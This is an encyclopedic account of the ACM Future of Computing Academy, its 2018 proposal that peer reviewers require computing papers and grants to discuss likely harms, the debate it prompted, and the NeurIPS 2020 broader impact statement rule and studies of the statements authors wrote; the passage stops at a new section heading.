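# The ACM Future of Computing Academy and its 2018 proposal to make peer review consider harm

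## The Academy: who set it up, what it did and how it ended

The ACM Future of Computing Academy was a group of early-career computing researchers and practitioners that existed from 2017 to 2021. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with about 100,000 members, created the Academy to involve younger people in its work and get their advice on what it should do next. The Academy's members were volunteers who ran a podcast and some other small projects and published discussion pieces. The group closed after its second two-year cycle.

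The Academy is best known for a single blog post. On 29 March 2018 twelve of its members, led by Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the likely harms of their research as well as its benefits. (The archived version, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues' *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), dates from December 2021, after the Academy had ended.) The journal Nature covered the idea that July, and Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, called it controversial. In August Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) described it as the highest-profile push of its kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on keeping AI from endangering humanity's survival, quotes the post at length on how rarely computer scientists write about the side effects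 of their work. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI research conferences, began to require a statement much like the one the twelve had proposed.

### How computing research gets approved

The way computing researchers publish helps explain why the twelve chose peer review. In most sciences, journal articles matter most, and researchers use conferences to discuss work in progress. Computing researchers instead send full papers to annual conferences, where reviewers read them and the organisers publish the accepted ones as proceedings. The leading conferences reject most of the papers they receive, so a hiring committee in computer science treats a paper at one of them roughly as a biology department would treat a paper in a top journal. The usual explanation for the preference for conferences is speed, since a conference decides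 within months and a journal may take a year or more. Hecht's *Curriculum Vitae*, for example, lists 77 refereed papers, all but a handful of them from conferences, and marks the prize-winners with notes such as "Top 1% of submissions".

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper or grant proposal before it is published or funded. The reviewers are usually unpaid and work in the same field as the authors. They can ask for a missing experiment, a comparison with earlier work, a more modest claim or a franker account of the limitations, and they can recommend rejection if they don't get it. The conference's programme chairs make the final decision, so no single reviewer's demand is binding, but at a conference that rejects most papers, one unconvinced reviewer can greatly reduce a paper's chances. Reviewers are free to ask what a new technique might do to society, but by custom they have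 looked for faults of method, plagiarism and conflicts of interest, and few authors would have expected the question.

Reviewers have a good deal of power over careers, and they don't use it very consistently. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) lists hiring, promotion and grants among the decisions that depend on peer-reviewed papers, and cites a 2014 study of NeurIPS reviewing, which found that 57% of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Anyone who wants reviewers to consider another criterion has to take into account how inconsistently they apply the existing ones.

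Research on human subjects needs separate approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee typically based at a university or hospital. The IRB looks mainly at risks to the participants: whether they have consented, whether the study could injure them, and whether their data are safe. What happens after the study is largely outside its responsibility. The US Department of Health and Human Services tells IRBs not to evaluate the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, since approvals might otherwise turn into political arguments. Much computing research has no human subjects in the relevant sense, so it never goes before an IRB. A researcher who builds a better method for generating fake video may not need approval, and if an IRB did examine the project, it would consider the participants and not the people a fake might later deceive.

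Grant review came closer to what the Academy's members wanted. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, has reviewers assess every proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit and "Broader Impacts", and applicants must write about both. NSF defines Broader Impacts as a project's potential to benefit society. Applicants therefore write about the students they will train and the problems they will help solve, and have little reason to mention harms. Hecht and colleagues saw this existing section as a place to discuss harms too.

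### Founding and members

ACM set up the Academy to involve younger practitioners, researchers, educators and entrepreneurs in the society. This was a priority for Vicki Hanson, who became ACM's president in July 2016. On taking office, Hanson asked two computer scientists, Matthias Kaiserswerth of the Hasler Stiftung, a Swiss foundation, and Aaron Quigley of the University of St Andrews in Scotland, to consider how ACM might do this better. They consulted existing academies, ACM's executives and governing Council, its Europe Council and its special interest groups. On their recommendation, the governing Council voted to establish the Academy, and Hanson announced it in a column in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine.

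Hanson wrote about opportunity, but the next president, Cherri Pancake, wrote in a late 2019 column, *Engaging Future Generations of ACM Leaders*, that recruiting younger members was a challenge for professional societies everywhere. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, a senior editor of the magazine, observed in a 2022 column, *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members*, that ACM's membership had grown only modestly through a decade in which the technology industry and computing degrees boomed. He suspected that the members were ageing too, which would threaten the society's long-term survival, and took the Academy to be ACM's answer to that threat.

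Kaiserswerth and Quigley formed the convening committee, and applications closed on 15 March 2017. Hanson expected applicants to be in their twenties or early thirties. The Academy first met in San Francisco on 25 June 2017, just after a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Turing Award, ACM's highest prize. The new members were also invited to that conference. Many participants at the meeting agreed that computer science had to do more about its harmful side effects, according to the University of Bremen, whose professor Johannes Schöning was a founding member. The idea of using peer review came out of the months of discussion that followed.

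People at ACM disagree about the founding year. Pancake put it in 2016, as did *ACM Announces New Members of Future of Computing Academy*, a notice from ACM-W Europe, the European branch of ACM's organisation for women in computing. But Kumar and De Russis, who led the Academy in 2019, wrote in a call for applicants that it dated from 2017. The two dates probably refer to different events. Hanson commissioned the plan in the second half of 2016. Hanson gave no date for the Council's vote, but it was most likely in late 2016, since the announcement, which Vardi dates to January 2017, already reports it. The public launch, the selection of members and the first meeting all took place in 2017.

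The first class had 46 members, originally from 19 countries, according to the University of Rochester, where one of them, Ehsan Hoque, taught. A second round in the summer of 2019 drew hundreds of applications and added 36 people. Pancake counted 17 countries in the enlarged membership, on all six inhabited continents. The two country counts may not be comparable, because the first used members' countries of origin and Pancake did not explain the second.

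Hanson insisted that membership was "a service commitment, not an award", and that members had to take an active part. Georgia Tech repeated the point when two of its assistant professors, Lauren Wilcox and Neha Kumar, joined the first class. In practice the distinction was hard to maintain. Pancake compared the selection process to the one for ACM's awards, the University of Michigan School of Information ran the headline *Sun Young Park selected for prestigious ACM initiative* (2017), and Hecht listed membership under awards on his CV. This is hardly surprising, since young academics in the field have to collect distinctions to get tenure. But it also means ACM was asking for unpaid work from people at the stage of their careers when they had the least time for it.

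Hecht was the first chair and was still in the post in July 2018, when Gibney wrote about the proposal. Kumar succeeded him for a two-year term that began in July 2019, according to Georgia Tech's *Neha Kumar Appointed Chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy* (2019). Her vice-chair was Luigi De Russis of the Politecnico di Torino, one of the 2018 proposal's twelve authors. Hanson had promised that the Academy would govern itself through an elected executive committee, but Hecht and Georgia Tech both describe the chair as "appointed". That may be loose wording, or ACM may have kept more control over the choice than Hanson's plan implied.

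### Projects

Members of the Academy were to devise pilot projects, and ACM would make the successful ones part of its regular practice. ACM-W Europe gave "crash courses" in AI and podcasts across disciplines as examples. Kumar and De Russis also mentioned public statements, summits and research manifestos in their call for applicants.

The ACM Future of Computing Academy's podcast, *Computing Across Disciplines*, featured interviews with people who had applied computing to other fields or had come to computing from another field. In the first episode, Steve Furber, a computer engineer at the University of Manchester, discussed computing and neuroscience. Later guests included Gordon Blair on ecology, Wendy Nilsen on how a funding agency sees interdisciplinary health research, and Pancake, who had spent a decade as an anthropologist studying the Maya peoples of Central America before moving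 into computing. Some of the Academy's 2019 recruits were also interested in working across disciplines. Ella Peltonen of the University of Oulu told ACM-W Europe that people who work on theoretical algorithms have trouble communicating with those who try to put them into practice, and even more trouble communicating with social scientists. Leila Bahri, a privacy specialist at the truck maker Scania, had applied to the Academy partly to work on privacy and the ethics of AI.

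The 2018 proposal appeared in a series of posts called "FCA Discussions". Hecht and colleagues wrote that posts in the series were meant to start discussion and were not "final, formal recommendations". The proposal was therefore neither ACM policy nor a settled position of the Academy, twelve of whose 46 members had signed it. Press coverage tended to make this unclear. Axios accurately attributed the proposal to a group of scientists within ACM, but then described the society's size and its dozens of journals, which could easily have led readers to think the society stood behind it. In 2018 NSF awarded Hecht $49,999 to take the subject further with a workshop on "Confronting and Mitigating the Negative Broader Impacts of Computing", a title that adds "negative" to the foundation's own term, "broader impacts".

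### Dissolution

The Academy ended in September 2021, shortly after Kumar's two-year term was due to run out. By then Hanson, who had launched it as president, was ACM's chief executive. The following year, Vardi found no trace of the Academy on ACM's website and only one statement about its closure, a sentence in a blog post by the Academy's own leaders. They reported that the ACM Council had approved the dissolution, on the understanding that "the Executive Committee" would work out the best way to involve early-career people in ACM. They gave no reason. Vardi wrote that after the "publicity blitz" of 2017, ACM had ended the Academy "quite stealthily".

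Vardi also asked around and got conflicting accounts. Vardi thought ACM's leaders had wanted change in principle but balked at it in practice, and cited a parallel case as evidence. In January 2018 Vardi had argued in print that ACM should do more about the social responsibility of computing professionals. ACM's leadership responded by asking Vardi to convene a task force, which made its recommendations to the Executive Committee in April 2019. The answer, Vardi wrote, was "a thundering silence". Vardi concluded that the leadership had let both initiatives lapse, and urged the officers about to take over in 2022 not to give up on either.

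The column is the fullest public account of how the Academy ended, but Vardi was not a detached observer. Vardi admits that the Academy had raised hopes of a revitalised ACM, and Hecht and colleagues thank Vardi in the 2018 post for contributing to their discussions. The silence that met the task force makes a similar indifference towards the Academy believable, but doesn't prove it. The members were unpaid and in the busiest years of their careers, and the group could have become inactive during the pandemic without ACM's leadership doing anything to end it. The one official sentence is also ambiguous. Vardi read it as a decision by ACM's leadership to dissolve the Academy, but the Council may have been approving a request from the members.

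## The 2018 proposal: what reviewers were to demand, and the objections

The complaint behind the 2018 proposal predated the Academy's first meeting. In *The 2016 U.S. Election and HCI*, a set of slides for a panel at a human-computer interaction conference, Hecht (2017) partly blamed computing for growing income inequality and advised researchers to "consider negative broader impacts". The following year, Hecht and eleven others published the proposal, a post that set out a way to make researchers do so.

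### What the twelve thought was wrong

Hecht and colleagues began with how computing researchers describe their own work. Researchers who automate part of a job call the task "time consuming" and its removal a benefit. Those who build software for generating video praise the quality of the video. Those who study crowdsourcing, where a company splits a job into small online tasks for many workers, point to the lower costs. The twelve wrote that in many subfields, papers and grant proposals without this positive framing are rare.

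Computing papers seldom mentioned the harms of technology, although these were often in the news by 2018. The proposal's twelve authors listed job losses from driverless vehicles, crowdworkers earning less than the minimum wage, thousands of road deaths linked to mobile devices, and false information on social media. On the loss of privacy, they could cite reports less than two weeks old about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They also quoted the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, who had asked people at technology companies about the dangers of their products and found that they "don't even have a pat rehearsed answer".

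The twelve compared this to doctors writing only about the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because a drug trial can measure side effects in the patients who take the drug, while a researcher presenting a new algorithm has to guess what other people will do with it. The twelve also gave no count of how many papers left out harms, and relied on examples and their own knowledge of the field.

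In *Efforts to acknowledge the risks of new AI technology*, Metz described a lip-reading system from Google Brain and DeepMind, two AI labs owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The system got about 40 percent of words wrong on the researchers' videos, while professional lip readers got about 86 percent wrong. The researchers presented it as a help for people with speech impairments. A system like that could presumably also transcribe private conversations from silent surveillance footage, the sort of use the twelve wanted authors to discuss.

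### What reviewers would ask for

Under the proposal, reviewers should require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors already wrote plenty about benefits, so in practice the rule would make them write about harms.

Hecht and colleagues used "rigorously" to mean that authors would have to support each claimed impact with references to earlier research, from inside and outside computing, or to articles in reputable media. The same standard would apply to benefits, where the twelve thought reviewers had accepted too many vague claims.

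"Reasonable" was harder to define, and the twelve proposed an initial test for reviewers. If a harm relevant to the paper had received significant media coverage, the authors should address it. An author with a new method for generating video would therefore have to discuss the threat to privacy and democratic debate, because journalists had already written a good deal about deepfakes. The twelve intended this test to be lenient and "author-friendly", and expected subfields to write more formal guidelines later, perhaps based on ACM's revised code of ethics, which was about to come out.

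A reviewer can apply the media test with a web search, but the test only covers harms that people already know about. When a technology is so new that no journalist has written about it, the authors may be the only people able to foresee a problem, and under this test a reviewer would have no grounds to ask them about it.

The twelve suggested that papers include a section called "Broader Impacts" or "Societal Impacts" near the end, where authors already put their limitations and future work. Applicants for NSF grants could use their existing Broader Impacts section.

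The rule would have covered research far removed from finished products. Researchers who work on data storage or graphics processors, for instance, would have had to consider that cheap storage and fast computation encourage companies to keep everything they can about their users. A paper on a new blockchain system would have had to discuss the system's energy use, especially if it presented the system as helping developing countries, many of which expect to suffer badly from climate change.

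Reviewers did not need a conference's approval to start. The twelve authors told them that in many fields they could apply the rule to the next paper they received and cite the post as their justification.

### Research that does more harm than good

Hecht and colleagues expected that honest accounting would show some computing research to be harmful on balance. They wanted reviewers to first encourage researchers in these cases to propose remedies, such as a complementary technology or a change in the law. For example, the inventor of a new crowdwork system might argue for extending minimum wage laws to temporary online workers, and should also check that the system would still be useful if those workers earned more. Hecht and colleagues thought most researchers could reach a net benefit this way.

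The twelve treated grants and papers differently when the work was likely to do net harm. They wanted reviewers to be "very critical" of such grant proposals, because researchers are not entitled to public money for work against the public interest. But they thought conferences should still publish a paper even if its reviewers and authors agreed that it would do more harm than good. The author would face consequences later, in hiring, tenure and promotion. Universities already penalise plagiarism, and the twelve wanted them to treat someone who "continuously chooses to conduct anti-social research" similarly, however rigorous the research.

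This division protects the scientific record, since nobody would suppress a sound result for being dangerous. It also creates a problem that the twelve did not address. An author who writes frankly about a project's harms produces evidence that a tenure committee could later use against them. Authors would therefore have good reason to admit only what reviewers insisted on, and reviewers often know less about the project than the authors do.

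The twelve gave technology journalists a job similar to that of reviewers, because companies release many products without peer review. They wanted reporters to ask researchers and firms about the downsides of their inventions, and to call other researchers if the answers were all positive. The twelve thought this mattered most for preprints, papers that authors post online before review, and some of them wanted the press to ignore preprints altogether. They admitted that journalists were in many cases well ahead of computer scientists in considering downsides. As a model of good practice, they cited a 2017 post by two Facebook researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, on whether social media is bad for its users, which covered both good and bad effects on well-being.

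The twelve predicted that if reviewers adopted the rule, researchers would read more social science, support policies that reduce the harms of technology, and redesign their own systems to do less damage. They also expected work on reducing harms to become more attractive. Hecht later told Quartz that because careers depend on publications, researchers who have to disclose serious harms in paper after paper may start choosing different projects. That is plausible, but the twelve themselves called it a hypothesis in 2018.

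### An example: robots for home care

One of the post's examples is a grant proposal for robots that would automate home care for older people and people with physical disabilities. The applicants say the robots will cut the cost of care and relieve workers of "repetitive" tasks. They don't mention that more than a million people in the United States work in home health care and that many could lose their jobs if the project succeeds. Hecht and colleagues thought this omission especially serious in a publicly funded project, because the care workers' taxes might pay for research that threatens their income.

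Under the new rule, reviewers would reject this proposal for "inaccurately representing the broader impacts of the proposed research". To succeed, the applicants would have to discuss the job losses rigorously, then either argue convincingly that the project would still do more good than harm or explain what further work would be needed for it to do so.

Reviewers would reject the funding proposal because its account is misleading, not simply because robots might put care workers out of a job. Applicants who properly addressed the possible job losses could still get funding. Harm matters at the next step, where reviewers would be very critical of applicants who cannot make a case for a net benefit.

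The twelve were easier on papers, as their example from digital health illustrates. An imaginary paper uses social media posts or data on people's movements to predict illness, and discusses only earlier diagnosis. Reviewers would again reject the paper for misrepresenting its impacts. It leaves out what could happen when someone collects and shares the personal data of large numbers of people, including unequal insurance coverage and even risks to national security. (The twelve cited the fitness app Strava, whose map of its users' exercise had revealed military sites.) It also leaves out people who don't own the devices that supply the data, whose illnesses the model may therefore predict badly.

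To get the paper accepted, the authors would have to rigorously discuss privacy, security and discrimination. Arguing that the work was beneficial overall would be "advisable (although not required)". So a paper could be accepted even if its authors conceded that it would do net harm, while a much more benign paper could be rejected because its authors didn't discuss privacy.

### The objections the twelve expected

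Hecht and colleagues anticipated four objections and replied to each. The replies are not equally good.

The twelve expected authors to protest that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that authors already make such predictions when they claim their work will benefit society, so asking them to consider harms only makes an existing practice more rigorous. They added that many harms are foreseeable, and that the effect of driverless cars on jobs had been obvious for years. This is the best of the four replies, because an author who promises cheaper health care cannot easily claim ignorance about privacy. It works less well for theoretical papers that claim no social benefit, and the twelve chose examples of harms that were already well known by 2018. The media test makes the objection easier to answer, but only because authors no longer have to make the hardest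 predictions.

Authors and reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a harm, or about how to weigh a harm against an unrelated benefit. For papers, the twelve replied that they don't need to agree, because authors only have to list the impacts. This is mostly true, but a reviewer still has to decide whether an omitted harm was "reasonable" and whether the discussion was rigorous enough. For grants, where someone does have to judge the balance, the twelve could only advise everyone to be lenient until better standards existed. They gave no answer for hiring committees, which would have to decide which research is "anti-social" and would need an agreed standard most.

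The reply on fairness is the weakest. The twelve accepted that standards would take time to develop and that some authors would meanwhile suffer more than others. They judged this harm "minimal" compared with the benefits, without estimating either, and said they expected some of their own papers to be affected. Accepting the risk for themselves was decent, but it didn't make the risk fair to others. They also made the problem worse by inviting individual reviewers to start at once. An author could follow a conference's published rules and still be marked down under a rule proposed in a blog post. Because only some reviewers would have applied the new criterion, reviewing would have depended even more on luck.

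The last worry was boilerplate, meaning stock paragraphs that authors copy from paper to paper. The twelve discouraged it but thought that even boilerplate would improve on papers that "almost never consider negative impacts at all". It is reasonable to prefer boilerplate to silence, but that preference is hard to reconcile with their demand for rigour. A stock paragraph could also do some damage if reviewers accepted it and everyone then considered the matter settled. The NeurIPS statements of 2020 later provided some evidence of how much boilerplate authors would write.

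### The debate outside the Academy

The post set off a long and combative thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Axios quoted one commenter who wrote that "engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role", and that they lacked the tools for it. The twelve's point about benefits answers part of this, since engineers who make claims about society in their introductions are already in the role, but it doesn't give them the tools. Sturdee, Lindley and colleagues (2021) conceded much of the commenter's point in *Consequences, Schmonsequences!*, a plan for a workshop on the subject. They called the proposal reasonable and feasible, but thought it had not caught on because nobody yet knew how to do it well. Authors had no training in thinking about consequences, and conference organisers didn't know how to word the requirement. The concession carries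 some weight because the workshop's organisers, who included Neha Kumar, then the Academy's chair, were sympathetic to the proposal.

Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, told Axios that bad people can always misuse new technologies and that researchers "cannot control them". Zheng worked on re-identification, which follows a person from one camera's footage to another's. It could help a parent find a lost child in an amusement park or a government track its citizens. Zheng was probably right that the inventor can't choose between those users, but the twelve had asked for disclosure, which doesn't depend on control, and in this case both uses are easy to describe. The objection also covers only deliberate misuse, whereas in the home-care example the jobs disappear because the robots work as their designers intended.

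Other researchers were more sympathetic. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at the AI company OpenAI, told Axios that the reluctance to deal with the ethics of research was "frankly shocking", and that the field had to regain public trust. Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called the reluctance a sign of moral laziness.

Redmon and Farhadi (2018) had already put a note about harm into a paper without any reviewer asking for it. *YOLOv3*, which came out within weeks of the Academy's post and does not cite it, presented an update to a fast program for finding and labelling objects in images. In a joking final section, Redmon and Farhadi asked what people were going to do with such detectors, and noted that much of the research was done at Google and Facebook or with military funding. (A footnote disclosed funding from Google and the US Office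 of Naval Research.) They concluded that researchers have a responsibility "to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". Redmon told Axios that the note followed a conversation at a conference in which a member of the military was excited about using the algorithm on drone footage.

The note is well remembered, but it probably would not have satisfied a reviewer who followed the proposal's rule. Redmon and Farhadi cited sources for two harmless uses of computer vision, counting zebras in a national park and tracking a pet cat, but none for the harmful uses.

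A group of doctoral students at the Stanford AI Lab recommended that researchers add ethics sections to their papers, as Margaret Mitchell of Google had done in a 2017 paper on predicting suicide risk. Mitchell and her co-authors had warned that others could abuse the method to single people out, and had anonymised their data. The students recognised that such a section takes effort and might hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, so they endorsed the 2018 proposal. The best practical argument for a rule is probably that voluntary disclosure puts frank authors at a disadvantage against those who mention only benefits. A rule would largely remove that disadvantage, but only if most reviewers at a conference applied it.

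Tapan Parikh's 2018 reply, as summarized by Sturdee and colleagues, raised the difficulty of keeping double-blind review fair, where authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Parikh also asked how reviewers would handle hotly contested ideological positions, and whether insiders would judge papers unfairly. One reviewer may think that gig-work platforms exploit people, for example, and another that they offer welcome flexibility, and authors writing about such a platform can't choose which of them reviews their paper. The twelve's reply that authors need only list impacts would help somewhat, as long as reviewers kept to it.

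At NeurIPS in December 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten told AI researchers to stop assuming that they knew what was best for people and to join the public debate, according to Axios' *AI makers get political* (2018). The twelve also wanted researchers to face the public's concerns, but they had chosen peer review, in which researchers answer mainly to one another.

Williams and Gilbert (2019), in *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, shared the proposal's aim but questioned whether most researchers know enough to carry it out. They argued that researchers need some knowledge of history and activist movements to recognise the important harms to marginalised people. They drew on feminist theory and disability studies, particularly Donna Haraway's concept of "situated knowledges", the idea that what people can know depends on their position in the world.

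*Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform* lists autism and wearable computing among its keywords and cites several systems for automatically detecting autistic people's repetitive movements. An engineer asked to list the risks of such a device might name false alarms and leaked data, while an autistic person might object to the monitoring itself, or to the assumption that the movements are a problem. The media test would be little help here, because harms to a small group often get little coverage, and reviewers with the same background as the author may overlook the same harms. The twelve had come close to the issue in their own example of a device that replaces a disabled person's human helper. They wanted its inventor to discuss the helper's loss of a job and the user's loss of companionship, but an inventor who had never talked to the users might not realise that they valued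 the companionship.

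## The NeurIPS 2020 statement: its rules and what authors wrote

In February 2020 NeurIPS announced a rule much like the one in the 2018 proposal. It applied to all of the more than 9,000 papers the conference received that year.

### The rule

In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the programme chairs required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". Ofer (2020) copied the same sentences onto the forum LessWrong on 24 February, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. This shows that the wording stayed the same when the organisers later moved the deadline from May to June.

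The organisers made the statement easy to write. It didn't count towards the eight-page limit, so authors lost no room for their results. NeurIPS (2020) said in its FAQ that authors could write that a broader impact discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application. The twelve had expected authors to produce boilerplate, and the organisers supplied some themselves. For a theoretical paper, authors could write "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and for other papers they could fill in a short template with slots for benefits and harms.

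NeurIPS required authors to include the statement when they submitted their papers, according to the programme chairs' account quoted in Jessica Hullman's *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), a blog post by a computer scientist at Hecht's university. About 9% of submissions lacked one. The chairs rejected none of them for it, but they would insist on a statement in the final version. The FAQ also asked for the section "in the submission for review", and the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) included a question about it. But Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told the technology news site VentureBeat (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, so as not to compromise double-blind review. He may have been thinking of the new funding disclosure, which authors added only after acceptance and which could easily have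 revealed who they were.

Reviewers had to answer yes, no or only partially when asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, but the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section.

A paper could still be rejected separately on ethical grounds. The chairs warned in the call that, whatever a paper's scientific quality, they might reject it for methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have "a primary purpose of harm or injury". The review form also asked reviewers to flag such papers, without letting the concern affect their score. If the area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, shared the concern, the paper went to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a follow-up study from Hullman's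 research group, says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, but the call and the conference's later actions contradict this.

### The first ethics review

The organisers invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in subjects such as AI policy and fairness. The reviewers assessed only the 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethical flag. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some authors had to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly in the broader impact section, and others had to change the research itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs didn't say what happened to the other two papers, which were presumably accepted without conditions. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes these figures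 from the chairs, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the same ones.

Thirteen papers is roughly one submission in 700. Reviewers may well have flagged more, since the ethics reviewers never saw papers that were going to fail on technical grounds. The chairs were pleased with the process, but the blogger at Computational Complexity pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria led to the four rejections. There might have been good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but the blogger saw "a fine line" between rejecting a paper for such reasons and rejecting it because one dislikes its results or research questions.

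Hullman pointed out that a candid statement could hurt its own author by alerting a reviewer to an ethical problem that the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could then flag the paper, and if it was rejected, the organisers could truthfully say that they hadn't rejected it for its statement, even though the statement had revealed the problem. Authors who knew of such a problem therefore had some reason to keep quiet, as they would have had under the 2018 proposal. However, some of the seven conditional acceptances required authors to be more open about risks. Nobody has reported a case in which a paper was rejected because its author was candid.

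### How close the rule came to the Academy's proposal

The organisers knew about the 2018 proposal. In the FAQ they sent authors who wanted "additional motivation and general guidance" to the paper by Hecht and colleagues and to a newer blog post in which Hecht gave advice on writing NeurIPS statements. They also recommended an unofficial guide, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues' *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The post and the guide are both about the NeurIPS rule, so they must have come after it. The organisers evidently trusted these writers to explain the requirement, but the reading list doesn't show where the idea for it came from.

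Their stated reason, as Prunkl and colleagues quote it, was that the field's influence on society had grown, so researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. At the 2019 conference the organisers had also suggested that they might ask authors to report their models' carbon footprints, which may have influenced the new rules. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a workshop at the 2020 conference, attributed the rules to growing concern about harmful research, some of it published at NeurIPS itself. Quartz wrote that Hecht "helped lay the groundwork" for impact statements, which seems about right. The proposal had set out such a rule in detail two years earlier, so it probably influenced the chairs, although the call doesn't mention the Academy and the FAQ doesn't credit the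 proposal with the idea.

The two rules differ on several points:

| | The 2018 proposal | NeurIPS 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Papers and grant proposals across computing, including basic infrastructure | Papers at one conference, with an opt-out for theory and very general methods |
| What authors must write | Benefits and harms, each supported by references | Benefits and harms, with no standard of evidence |
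| Poor or missing disclosure | Reason to reject | Not a reason to reject by itself |
| Harmful research, honestly described | Publish the paper, but be very critical of the grant proposal | Possible rejection after ethics review |
| Who applies the rule | Any reviewer, immediately | The whole conference, after public notice |

NeurIPS nearly reversed what the proposal's twelve authors had wanted for papers, since a paper could get in with an evasive statement but fail the ethics review if it described its harms honestly. But the conference-wide rule was fairer in one respect, because authors knew about it before they submitted.

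Hecht's 2020 advice followed the original proposal. Hullman quotes Hecht telling authors, many of whom would also be reviewing, that "it's not your job as a reviewer to judge submissions for their impacts". Hecht said reviewers should judge how rigorously authors disclosed those impacts, and be tolerant while norms developed. Hecht added that the NeurIPS leadership should probably address the question directly. Reviewers used the review form to assess whether the statement was adequate, which fitted this advice fairly well. But the organisers never defined "adequately", and authors faced no penalty solely because a reviewer marked their statement inadequate.

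### Reactions to the announcement

Roger Grosse, a researcher at the Vector Institute for AI in Toronto, complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". According to VentureBeat, he wanted to leave social impact to researchers who specialise in it, and suggested requiring the conference's corporate sponsors to publish statements about their own impact.

Joseph Redmon, who had put a half-joking note about harm into the YOLOv3 paper, replied to Grosse from experience. Redmon had once believed that science was apolitical, but had since given up computer vision research over worries about its uses. Redmon also said that conferences would publish virtually no research on facial recognition if they took its broader impact seriously. The reply is a good answer to the idea that only specialists need to think about harm, but it doesn't address Grosse's worry that authors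 would trivialise the exercise by not taking it seriously.

Deborah Raji, a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, called the rules a step in the right direction. She argued that companies turn AI research into products so quickly that authors should think about how others will use it, and that leaving this to ethics researchers was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, similarly told Quartz that there was "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life. Raji conceded that researchers' education hadn't given them a vocabulary for the subject, and thought this was why some were "freaking out a little bit".

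Readers of Ofer's post on LessWrong disagreed about the rule. One called it "wokeness gone wild". Gordon Seidoh Worley expected plenty of fluff but thought the habit might gradually make concern about safety more respectable. David Kristoffersson liked the rule but predicted that without guidance people would "think of wildly different things". Littman told VentureBeat that the norms were not yet established and that they would probably form over the next several conferences. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

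### Length and opt-outs

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) gathered the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Its lead author, Carolyn Ashurst, had also worked on the unofficial guide and the workshop. The average statement was about seven sentences and 169 words long, close to the 191 words of the example that the organisers had recommended to authors. The median was 138 words.

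The shortest statements said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and few research teams could afford to employ people to do that.

Ashurst and colleagues judged that 185 papers, or 10%, had opted out. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt, a lenient test that even a statement made up of platitudes could pass. They read the 361 shorter statements individually and found 74 ambiguous (in one, the authors wrote only that their method "brings risk"). They classed 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Classing none of them as opt-outs would give a figure of 7%, and classing all of them would give 11%, so the result doesn't depend much on these decisions.

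Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers and 24% of optimization papers, compared with 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Theory and optimization papers also had the shortest statements, averaging just under 120 words, while those in applications and social aspects averaged more than 200. Still, three quarters of theory papers contained some attempt at a statement, even though the organisers had told people doing very theoretical work that they didn't have to write one.

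Among papers on applications, statements in natural language processing averaged 340 words. The GPT-3 paper raised that average considerably, but without it the average was still 223, about a third more than the 166 words in computer vision. This is a little surprising, since computer vision includes the surveillance technology that had led Redmon to quit the field.

Opt-out rates varied less by affiliation, from 11% for papers by academics alone to 9% for papers by academics and company researchers together and 7% for papers from industry alone. But the industry figure is based on eight opt-outs among 122 papers. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers entirely from China. Ashurst and colleagues thought different attitudes to AI ethics might explain this, but so might the effort of writing in a second language. Only three papers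 had an author at an African institution, which limits whose ideas of harm the statements could reflect.

### Benefits, harms and vagueness

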